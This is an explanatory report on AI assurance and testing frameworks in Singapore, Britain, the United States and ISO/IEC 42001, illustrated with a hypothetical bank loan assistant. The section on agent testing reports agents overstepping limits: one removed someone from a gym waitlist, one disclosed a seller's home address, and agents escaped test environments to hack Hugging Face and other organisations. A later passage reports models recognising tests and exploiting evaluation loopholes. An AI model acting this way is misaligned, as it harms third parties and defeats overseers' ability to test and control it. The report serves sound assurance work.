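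**Job interviews.** MIND Interview, a Taiwanese startup, sells a tool that scores candidates' answers to interview questions. *Fairly AI x Mind* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI gave the tool identical answers from invented candidates of different sexes and races, then compared the scores. Fairly AI used the "four-fifths rule", which requires a ratio of at least 0.80 between groups. The bank's first rule uses the same figure, but its applicants differ in income and debts, which might explain part of a gap. Here the answers were identical, so only the demographic details could explain a consistent difference, yet a ratio of 0.85 would still pass. The case study gives the threshold but not the tool's scores.

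The pilot also showed that testing depends on local context. Fourtitude's customer service chatbot serves Malaysian clients, and AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) explains that cultural norms and legal precedents determine whether a borderline answer is acceptable. Fourtitude had to supply examples before its tester, AIDX, could write relevant prompts. Without a comparable system as a baseline, the testers also found it hard to interpret the share of attacks that succeeded.

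Thirteen of the 17 projects reported difficulty finding suitable test data, making it the most common problem. Standard benchmarks were seldom suitable, and only five projects used them. Many organisations had few historical records, so testers generated artificial ones or varied real examples. The AI Verify Foundation also warns that metrics with the same name can measure different things. A "faithfulness" score, for example, may count claims that the source supports or claims that it does not contradict. An invented detail that the source does not mention passes only under the second definition.

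At least 13 projects used AI judges, and at least 13 used human reviewers. Testers found AI judges necessary for assessing large numbers of free-text answers, but most checked the judges extensively against human opinion. Where fixed rules determined the correct answer, as with the hospital's guidelines, ordinary code could assess answers more transparently. Experts also had to choose which risks to test, label the test data and interpret the results, and organisations tended to underestimate how much expert time this would take.

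### What a clean result allows

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases, because planning took up much of the available time. Suppose the bank makes 300 independent attempts to get the assistant to reveal another customer's debts, and all of them fail. The assistant could still leak data on a later attempt.

But if the assistant leaked in 1% of such attempts, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A true failure rate of about 1% is therefore compatible with the clean result at the usual 95% confidence level. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of trials. For 100 clean trials the limit is about 3%, and for 50, which is within the Starter Kit's suggested minimum for a narrow topic, it is about 6%. If staff put 20,000 similar requests to the assistant in a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about 200 leaks.

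Detecting rare failures requires far larger tests. IMDA's Starter Kit states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, and a guest article in the pilot report repeats the figure. This figure is too low. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

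The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the use the bank cares about. Three hundred rewordings of ten attacks provide much less information than 300 different attacks. A large number of prompts does not guarantee that either assumption holds. PRISM Eval's software refined its prompts in response to the chatbot's replies, so its 27,000 attempts are not a random sample of what travellers type. They are better evidence of how hard the chatbot is to break than of how often it will fail in normal use.

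### The sandbox and the kit for agents

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Like the pilot, it connects organisations that build or deploy generative AI with specialist testers, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It extended testing to agents and to prompt injection attacks, which plant instructions in an application's input, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025).

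AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* lists case studies in fields such as recruitment, education, legal services and finance. In *CityInsights*, Knovel Engineering tested a chatbot that lets managers at the property group City Developments question its sales, hotel and financial data. Part of the chatbot works as an agent, and the tests covered hallucination among other risks. In *AGILTrust*, AIDX tested a platform for detecting misinformation, including its predictions of how people would react to a piece of media.

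Safeguards, like tests, need to suit their context. At an industry round table, the AI Verify Foundation presented a customer service chatbot whose testers had added religious, royal, political and racial sensitivities to the usual risks. The foundation concluded that companies cannot copy guardrails, the limits on what an application accepts and produces, from one setting to another.

Agents were still uncommon in the pilot, where three of the 17 applications used an LLM to direct a series of steps. In AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*, an IBM speaker reported that most of the company's clients in the region were keen on agents that use tools over several steps but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now.

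On 14 October 2026 IMDA released its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, which draws on the sandbox and on consultation with more than 20 companies. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps. Here is how they might apply if the bank let its assistant request documents from applicants and send out decisions on small loans:

1. **Identify the risks.** The bank lists what the agent can reach and change, such as credit files and outgoing letters.
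2. **Design the tests.** It writes tasks with a known correct result and known limits, including some that tempt the agent to exceed its permissions.
3. **Analyse the results and logs.** It checks the decision, then reads the record of which files the agent opened and which actions it took.
4. **Monitor continuously and retest.** It watches the agent in service and repeats the tests, for example after a change of model.

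The third step differs most from ordinary output testing. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit checks the tools an agent used, the information it accessed, the decisions it made along the way, and whether it kept within its permissions. A chatbot usually affects the world only through its final answer, but an agent can do harm before it gives one, and the answer may show no sign of that harm.

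IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, illustrated this with recent incidents. One agent, asked to book a gym class in Australia, exploited a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Checking only whether the user had a place in the class would have missed this. Another agent, handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

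Logs also help testers find the source of a failure. If a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly about 90% of the time. Testers can see from the final results that about one task in ten failed, but not at which step. In the pilot, the testing firm Advai used its knowledge of the hand-offs between steps to refine its attacks on Checkmate, a service that checks suspected scams.

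Testing an agent can itself be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI software repository Hugging Face to complete a task. Chee notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported that their agents had also hacked other organisations. The bank would want to test its agent on copies of its records, with no way to reach real customers, but the more artificial the setting, the less the agent may behave as it would in service.

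Methods for testing agents are still developing internationally. Government AI safety institutes and other bodies from nine participants, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Commission and the United Kingdom, have jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The aim was to align the participants' approaches, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

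### How reliable the tests are

A test is valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which draws on tests of several chatbots, argues that most safety benchmarks are inadequate for applications because they test models alone and in unrealistic conditions. For example, SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, although few people ask chatbots such questions, and AIR-Bench 2024 leaves out the other components of an application. This is a good reason not to treat a vendor's benchmark score as a finding about the bank's assistant. It does not show how misleading the score is, or in which direction, because the bank's filters may make the assistant safer than the model while its data connections create new ways to fail.

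Evaluators introduce errors of their own. IMDA warns that AI judges can give different verdicts on the same answer, score longer answers higher, and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. In the pilot report, a partner at the accounting firm PwC says that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

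Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a result when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will flag 18 of the 20, plus 49 of the other 980. It reports a failure rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and nearly three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. If human reviewers then examine only the flagged answers, they will correct the false alarms but never see the two unsafe answers the judge missed. They also need to examine a sample of the unflagged answers, which has to be large when failures are rare. Human labels are imperfect too, since people disagree about subjective matters such as veiled insults.

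Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on 3 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*). The report finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations (quoted in Briefly, *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). It concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

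That finding concerns general-purpose models, and it does not show that a loan assistant built on one would behave differently under test. If the assistant did, a larger sample would not help, because the rule of three would give a more precise failure rate for behaviour during tests but leave the rate in service unknown. More realistic tests give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and logs from actual use provide a separate check. The bank could have staff verify a random sample of the assistant's real summaries each month and compare the error rate with the test result. If the test gave 1% and the live sample gives 4%, the bank should stop relying on the test figure, whether the model recognised the test or the test prompts were too easy.

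## Assurance frameworks in Britain, the United States and industry

A supplier that tells the bank it "follows an AI assurance framework" could mean many different things. AI Verify and the Starter Kits help a company test its own application. Britain has published a plan for improving the firms that check other companies' AI, and a separate testing guide for government departments. The best-known American framework is a guide to managing risk, and private organisations run schemes with their own criteria for auditors. The bank therefore has to find out who assessed what, and what statement they issued.

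### Britain's plan for the assurance market

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) focused on the quality of assessors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, employing about 12,500 people and adding roughly £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third parties were a fairly small part of that market, and DSIT identified four obstacles to their growth.

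The first is that customers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. Some organisations already certify people's competence in AI assurance, but none had accreditation from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Skilled assessors are also scarce, because they may need to understand machine learning, law and the sector that uses the system. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, found in research with DSIT that assurance firms mostly train their auditors in-house and that newcomers have no clear route into the work.

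Even a skilled assessor needs access to the system, ranging from documents alone to the model's inner workings, depending on the service. Companies may refuse access for fear of exposing trade secrets, or they may share more than the assessor needs and create a security risk. A secure enclave is a partial solution. It is a closed computing environment where an assessor can run tests without taking the model away. The government's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The last obstacle is a shortage of places where developers and assessors can work out new methods together.

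DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. Professionalisation would certify or register individual assessors. Process certification would give a quality mark to a method, such as a firm's procedure for bias audits. Accreditation would recognise the firm itself as competent.

DSIT preferred professionalisation for the near term, mostly because it thought certification and accreditation were premature. Standards for assessing AI are new, and certifying a method now might suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to update. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT product security, takes six months to a year on average. Accreditation requires standards to assess firms against, and few exist. When DSIT wrote, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify organisations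 against ISO/IEC 42001.

Some of this also counts against professionalisation, since an examination for assessors needs agreed content. DSIT conceded that a regulated professional body might be premature and proposed to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework. This order is sensible because a trained person can use judgement where a standard is missing. But an assessor's credential is only indirect evidence about the bank's loan assistant, and DSIT excluded the certification of AI products from its plan.

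ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, points to ISAE 3000, an existing international standard for assurance engagements, in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). ICAEW's head of technology policy considers the standard applicable to AI but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

### What survived the change of government

In June 2026 DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the consortium's tasks as developing a code of ethics and a skills and competencies framework, and raising the standing of assurance services. TechUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group. Its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) states that the code will be voluntary.

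A new government under Andy Burnham then disbanded DSIT, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. The official website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the previous government, but the work has continued. According to TechUK's *One year on*, the consortium is working on the code, the skills framework and a map of the information that developers should give assessors. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, kept responsibility for AI and joined the cabinet.

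The roadmap's £11 million innovation fund also led to a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The centre spent September and early October 2026 collecting evidence on which testing problems to tackle first. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a measurement institute might help because a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its result and how far the result applies elsewhere.

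The new government's larger commitment is to the AI Security Institute, which studies the most advanced models. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, about eleven times the innovation fund. Little of that testing is likely to concern a bank's loan assistant. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including that lack of power and the independent verification of safety claims.

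### A testing framework for government departments

The Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of public-sector testers, has a more practical framework for British officials who build or buy AI. It held a workshop in March 2025 and published a trial version of the framework that June, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's blog post *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025). The framework covers rule-based systems, predictive models, generative AI and agents.

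Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets out 11 principles. Teams should:

- test in conditions that resemble real use
- examine the quality and diversity of the data
- test how the system behaves when it acts without supervision
- retest when the model or its data change
- match the depth of testing to the risk
- check that people can explain or interpret the outputs
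- treat ethical problems as risks that a test can reveal
- look for behaviour that nobody intended
- check that the system fails safely
- measure speed and resilience as well as accuracy
- build quality in from the start

The tests come in nine modules: data and inputs, functionality, fairness, explainability, robustness, efficiency, integration with other systems, acceptance by users and ethics reviewers, and monitoring in service. A team chooses the modules that suit its system. For example, if a department grants hardship loans to people with income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000, testers check functionality by trying an applicant who meets both conditions, applicants who fail one or both, and one who earns exactly £20,000, whom the system should refuse. Testers cannot list every case for a language model that writes the decision letters, so they combine automated scores with human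 judgements of accuracy and tone.

Departments should document their performance targets at the planning stage, before they have results. Boban's examples include a false negative rate of 5% for one group and 9% for another. If the team had set a limit of 3 percentage points, this 4-point gap would require it to fix the model or have somebody approve the remaining difference and give reasons.

The testing phase usually ends with a recommendation to deploy, deploy with conditions or do more work, and senior officials then decide. AI Verify reports contain no such recommendation. The recommendation is still a first-party judgement in most cases, although high-risk systems may need an external audit. Departments can also adapt the framework's contents, so two departments could claim to follow it after doing very different amounts of testing.

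One suggested measure is the override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that staff reverse. Boban warns that a high rate may point to a poor model or to distrust. A very low rate can also be a bad sign, as with the loan officer who accepted nearly every recommendation. A department could test whether staff are still checking by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

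### The NIST risk framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, grouped under four functions. GOVERN covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Under MAP, the organisation works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It assesses those risks under MEASURE and decides what to do about them under MANAGE.

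MEASURE comes closest to the tests in earlier sections. It has four parts, which at the bank might work as follows:

- **Choosing methods.** The bank selects metrics for the most significant risks first and documents any risk it will not or cannot measure.
- **Evaluating the system.** This is the longest part, with 13 of the function's 22 outcomes. The bank examines validity and reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy, fairness and environmental impact, in conditions similar to those of actual use.
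- **Tracking risks over time.** The bank watches for new problems after release and gives applicants a way to report errors and appeal against decisions.
- **Checking the measurements.** It asks users and specialists whether its metrics capture what matters and whether performance has improved or declined.

The fairness outcome requires the bank to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it doesn't name a metric or threshold. The bank also sets its own tolerance for risk. MEASURE calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, which reduces the risk of developers assessing their own work. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so a company that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" is making its own claim. A reader can fairly ask which outcomes the company achieved and what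 it measured for each.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Audit guidelines that the Cloud Security Alliance issued in June 2026 still direct auditors to the framework.

### NIST's draft standard on testing

MEASURE lists outcomes for companies but gives little help in deciding what kind of test could support them. NIST began to address this with a "zero draft", a preliminary text that it hands to standards committees to develop. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines that text and defines four terms.

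*Evaluation* is the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria by a documented method. *Testing* is one such method and means much the same as in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. *Verification* is checking whether the system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking whether it suits its intended use. If the bank's specification calls for summaries of under 200 words, the vendor can verify the assistant without knowing anything about the bank. Validation requires knowing how loan officers use the summaries. A 150-word summary fails validation if it leaves out a second mortgage.

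British officials could easily misunderstand an American report because the British cross-government framework and NIST define "testing" and "evaluation" differently. In the British framework, "testing" means checking the whole system and "evaluation" means assessing the model inside it. NIST treats testing as a kind of evaluation, and either can apply to a model or to a system. A supplier's "model evaluation" might therefore consist of a benchmark, interviews with users or both.

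NIST acknowledges limits to all four activities. Nobody can formally verify most large models, and some characteristics of systems built on language models are probably impossible to establish with certainty. The model's developers seldom know how the bank will use it, and the bank lacks their technical knowledge. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical. If the bank described applicants by ten attributes with three possible values each, it would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to test for a single wording of the instructions. Evaluators therefore have to sample, and their results are probabilities that apply for a limited time.

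NIST decided not to prescribe methods in detail because they are changing quickly. The standard would help an organisation state its objectives, derive requirements from them and choose suitable evaluations. This would make reports easier to compare, though a company could follow the standard and still choose a lenient threshold.

NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. It planned to write the full text, consult again and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international AI subcommittee, SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposed the project and SC 42 accepted it, the draft would go through the usual votes, and NIST would have no more say than any other contributor.

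### Private schemes

Private schemes can turn general outcomes into criteria that an auditor can check. HITRUST, an American company known for certifying information security in health care, offers a certification for the security of AI systems. A company seeking certification hires an outside firm from HITRUST's approved list and also pays HITRUST, which reviews the firm's work and decides whether to certify.

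The requirements cover red teaming and other security evaluations, changes to models, logs of inputs and outputs, an inventory of data sources, and plans for responding to incidents. A certificate would give the bank some reason to believe that a vendor protects its assistant against tampering, but it would not show that the assistant treats men and women alike.

HITRUST presents its certification as a supplement to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers many more risks but deliberately does not go deep into security. HITRUST publishes a crosswalk, a table that maps the items of one framework to those of another, and warns that its requirements may only partly cover the matching items. The table links 12 HITRUST requirements to ISO/IEC 42001. Together, these requirements map to 15 of the standard's 38 reference controls, but to none of the controls on assessing an AI system's impact on people.

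HITRUST also makes mistakes in two of the 12 entries, those on assigning responsibilities and updating written policies. It cites clauses such as "Maintaining accountability when introducing AI", which are not in ISO/IEC 42001. They come from ISO/IEC 38507, separate guidance on how boards should govern AI.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for companies that build, host or use AI. Companies can assess themselves against the matrix, and auditors can use it to check them. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains what an auditor should look for at a company that builds applications on AI models, such as the vendor of the bank's assistant.

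One control requires the company to check what users type, to block hostile instructions. The auditor verifies that written procedures and technical filters exist, that red teams periodically attack the application in several languages, and that the company acts on their findings. For agents, the auditor verifies that the company has defined which actions and connections each agent may use. These checks go well beyond whether a policy exists, but the auditor mostly examines tests that others ran, and the guidelines for these controls set no limit on the share of attacks that may succeed.

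Another control requires an independent assessment at least once a year. To verify this, the auditor collects reports from other schemes, such as ISO 27001 certificates for information security, and checks whether their scope included AI-specific risks. The vendor might hold a valid security certificate that covers its data centre but not the assistant.

### When the assessed company pays

HITRUST's customers pay for their own assessments, as companies usually do for audits against the AI Controls Matrix and for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An assessor who fails a client may lose next year's fee. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect.

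Letting vendors choose which assessments to publish can distort results even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose an unfit assistant has a 10% chance of passing any one assessment by mistake. If its vendor hires five assessors whose errors are independent and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A buyer who sees only the favourable report cannot know about the other four. Requiring companies to register each assessment before it begins would expose the unpublished ones, as registration does for clinical trials.

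The most familiar remedy is accreditation, in which an outside body checks the assessor's impartiality. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog post, argues that requirements should be strict enough to ensure quality and impartiality without keeping out new firms that may have better methods. But accreditation bodies generally charge the firms they accredit, so a weaker form of the same conflict of interest remains. The British consortium's code of ethics may help an assessor resist pressure, but it is voluntary, so the least scrupulous firms can ignore it.

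A stronger remedy is to stop the company from choosing and paying its assessor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. Under the ordinary system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

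The experiment is good evidence that how auditors are paid and selected affects what they report. Copying it for AI would be harder, because two honest assessors of the loan assistant might choose different fairness metrics and reach opposite conclusions. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an agreed way to measure it, so a second reading could expose a false one. Random assignment and rechecking would work best where a scheme had already fixed the metric, the threshold and the sample.

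The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, connects certification with insurance against the agents' failures. An insurer that pays for failures has a financial reason to want accurate tests, at least for the losses its policy covers. That reason may not extend to wrongful refusals by the assistant, because an applicant who is refused may never make a claim.

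The table compares the frameworks with AI Verify. It omits NIST's draft testing standard, which would guide evaluations but would not set criteria for a system or company.

| Framework | Object | Assessor | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | An AI system and the company's practices around it | Usually the company itself | Mostly documents, with a few measured results | A report with no overall grade |
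| British roadmap (preferred route) | People who assess AI | A professional body, if one sets up a scheme | Skills, qualifications and experience | Professional certification or registration |
| British testing framework | A public-sector AI system, including its models | The department, sometimes with an external auditor | Test results, user feedback and approval records | A recommendation on whether to deploy |
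| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An organisation's handling of AI risks, including how its systems perform | The organisation, with outsiders if it wishes | Measurements and documents that the organisation selects | The organisation's own claim, with no NIST certificate |
| HITRUST AI security certification | The security of an AI system and of the organisation running it | An approved outside firm, with review by HITRUST | Policies, records and checks of security controls | A certificate from HITRUST |
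| AI Controls Matrix | A company's controls over its AI | The company or an outside auditor | Policies, logs, settings and red-team reports | A self-assessment or an audit result |

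## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services built on AI. This section assumes that a vendor built the bank's loan assistant, but the standard still applies to the bank because the bank uses the assistant.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is identical to the international text, has 52 numbered pages. The requirements in clauses 4 to 10 fill 12 of them, the list of controls in Annex A fills 4, and the guidance on those controls in Annex B fills 25.

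### A structure shared with other standards

ISO gives its management system standards the same clause numbers, titles and core wording. For example, clause 9.2 covers internal audits in ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). An organisation that already has audits, reviews and document control for another of these standards can extend them to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly adds the AI risk process, the assessment of each system's impact on people, and the controls.

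*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the supply-chain company TVS SCS UK did this for an internal AI assistant. The company first mapped the main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing management systems. It then reused its ISO/IEC 27001 processes for data and cybersecurity, including a periodic risk assessment based on likelihood and impact. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, organisations without such systems may need more time because they may lack regular reviews, involved leaders or formal risk management.

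### Context, leadership and support

Under clause 4, the bank works out which internal and external issues affect its use of AI, such as lending law and its contract with the vendor. It also determines its role for each system. The vendor produces the assistant and the bank uses it, so different controls may apply to them. The bank then identifies interested parties, such as applicants and regulators, and decides which of their requirements to address through the management system.

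The bank must also document the scope of that system. The AIQI Consortium confirms that the scope can be a single department. "Top management" then means the people who run that department, so the bank's chief executive might not be involved.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy. The policy has to suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. Top management also assigns people to ensure conformity and report on performance. Clause 5 lists no principles that the policy must contain. Fairness, for example, is one of 11 objectives in Annex C that an organisation might choose, whereas it is one of 11 fixed principles in AI Verify.

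Clause 7 covers support: resources, competent staff, awareness of the policy, communication, and document control. If loan officers check the assistant's recommendations, the bank needs evidence that they have the education, training or experience to do so.

### From risk assessment to corrective action

In the central process, which covers the other four clauses, the organisation plans under clause 6, carries out the plans under clause 8, checks the results under clause 9 and corrects problems under clause 10. Here is how the process might work for the loan assistant.

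**Risk criteria.** The bank first decides how to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. Suppose it scores the consequence and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and treats any result above 9 as unacceptable. The standard requires criteria but does not prescribe a scale.

**System impact assessment.** The bank assesses what the assistant's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. For example, a wrongful refusal might prevent a creditworthy applicant from buying a home. One foreseeable misuse is a loan officer accepting every recommendation without reading it. The bank documents the result and considers it in the risk assessment, so it makes sense to do the impact assessment first, although it comes later in the standard.

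**Risk assessment.** The bank identifies risks to its AI objectives, analyses their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the risks with its criteria. It rates unfair refusals 4 for consequence and 3 for likelihood. Multiplying these gives 12, which is above the bank's limit, so the risk needs treatment. The bank must design its method so that repeated assessments can give consistent, valid and comparable results.

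**Risk treatment.** The bank chooses controls, such as a fairness test before each release and a second review of refusals. It estimates that these reduce the likelihood to 2 and the score to 8. It compares its controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked any, then writes a statement of applicability and a treatment plan. The designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

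Under clause 8, the bank carries out the plan and checks that it works. It repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change, such as a new underlying model. It also has to control relevant products and services from outside suppliers, so it can't leave the assistant entirely to the vendor.

**Internal audit.** Impartial auditors check at planned intervals whether the management system meets the standard and the bank's own requirements, and whether staff follow it in practice. They might find, for example, that nobody ran the fairness test after the vendor replaced the model in March.

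**Management review.** Top management periodically examines trends in audit results, measurements and past failures, and decides what to improve. The bank chooses how often to hold these reviews, as it does for audits.

**Corrective action.** The missed test is a nonconformity, meaning a failure to fulfil a requirement. The bank runs the test and re-examines the applications it decided in the meantime. It looks for the cause and finds that the vendor never told the testers about the update. It checks whether its other AI systems have the same problem, changes the vendor's contract to require notice of updates, and later reviews whether the change worked.

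### Separate guidance on impact assessment

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025 to help organisations carry out the impact assessment. It contains guidance and no requirements, so an organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following it. The final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers when to assess a system, how much of it to include, and who should be responsible. It recommends considering a new assessment when the law or the system's data, performance, users or surroundings change, and completing it before making the change that prompted it.

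The draft also allows triage, in which an organisation uses a short assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one. An organisation that reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems should document what it means by the term. The bank could decide, for example, that the loan assistant needs a full assessment and that an AI tool for booking meeting rooms needs only the short one.

*ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary of the published version of the standard by the law firm CMS, describes how organisations set thresholds for "sensitive" uses, those that could seriously harm people. Organisations base these thresholds on law, ethical frameworks, stakeholders' expectations and the state of the art, and decide who must approve such uses. The standard's annexes include a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a template for the assessment.

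This guidance helps a bank identify whom the assistant might harm, but it helps much less with measuring the harm. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* compares a draft of the guidance with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and it leaves a blank beside the framework's outcome on identifying and applying appropriate methods and metrics.

### The 38 controls

Annex A arranges its controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10.

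| Group | Controls | Example of what the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Reviews its AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Gives people a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documents the data, tools, computers and people behind a system |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assesses effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Specifies, tests, deploys, monitors and logs its systems |
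| A.7 Data | 5 | Records where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Lets outsiders report harmful effects |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keeps a system to its intended uses |
| A.10 Suppliers, partners and customers | 3 | Checks that suppliers fit its approach to responsible AI |

Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something. Others, such as A.10.2, call only for action. Under A.10.2, the organisation divides responsibility for a system among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties.

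Annex B explains how to implement each control. Its status is confusing because its heading labels it "normative", the term for binding parts of a standard, yet its guidance uses "should", which marks a recommendation. An organisation has to consider the guidance when it chooses controls, and an auditor could reasonably question one that had never looked at it. But the organisation may modify the guidance or replace it with its own method, and need not justify doing so in the statement of applicability.

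### Why an organisation may leave out a control

Annex A is a reference list of 38 controls, and organisations do not have to use all of them. A control is a measure for treating a risk, so an organisation that does not face the risk gains nothing from the control. Requiring all 38 would create paperwork for activities that some organisations never carry out.

The statement of applicability shows which controls the organisation considers necessary, with its reasons for including or excluding controls. Acceptable reasons for exclusion include a risk assessment that finds the control unnecessary and the absence of any outside requirement for it. Part of the bank's statement might look like this:

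| Control | Included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.3 Documentation of design and development | No | The vendor designs and develops the assistant, and no law requires the bank to keep these records |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Yes | A model update could change how the assistant treats applicants |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Yes | The bank relies on the vendor to correct faults |
| The bank's own control on access to credit files | Yes | Annex A has no specific control on what an AI system may access |

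As the last row shows, an organisation must also add controls if its risks call for them.

An organisation can exclude controls in Annex A, but not requirements in clauses 4 to 10. If the bank excluded all four controls on impact assessment, it would still have to assess the assistant's impact under clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4.

An exclusion is only as sound as the risk assessment behind it. A bank that never identified unfair refusals as a risk could exclude a relevant control and give a reason that fits its own records. To detect this, a reader would need to compare the statement with what the assistant does.

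### What the standard requires about testing

Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to decide and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and to set criteria for when and how to apply those measures. The bank might document one test of whether the assistant's summaries meet their specification and another of whether loan officers can rely on them. The control leaves the choice of tests to the bank, and its wording does not require the system to pass them.

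Under the further guidance in Annex B, the organisation should evaluate the system against the criteria it has documented, which can include acceptable error rates, and should consider how well the test data represent the intended use. If the system does not meet the criteria, the organisation should reconsider the intended use, the performance requirements or how it manages the effects on people. The bank could therefore respond to a failed test by improving the assistant, restricting it to small loans or lowering the target.

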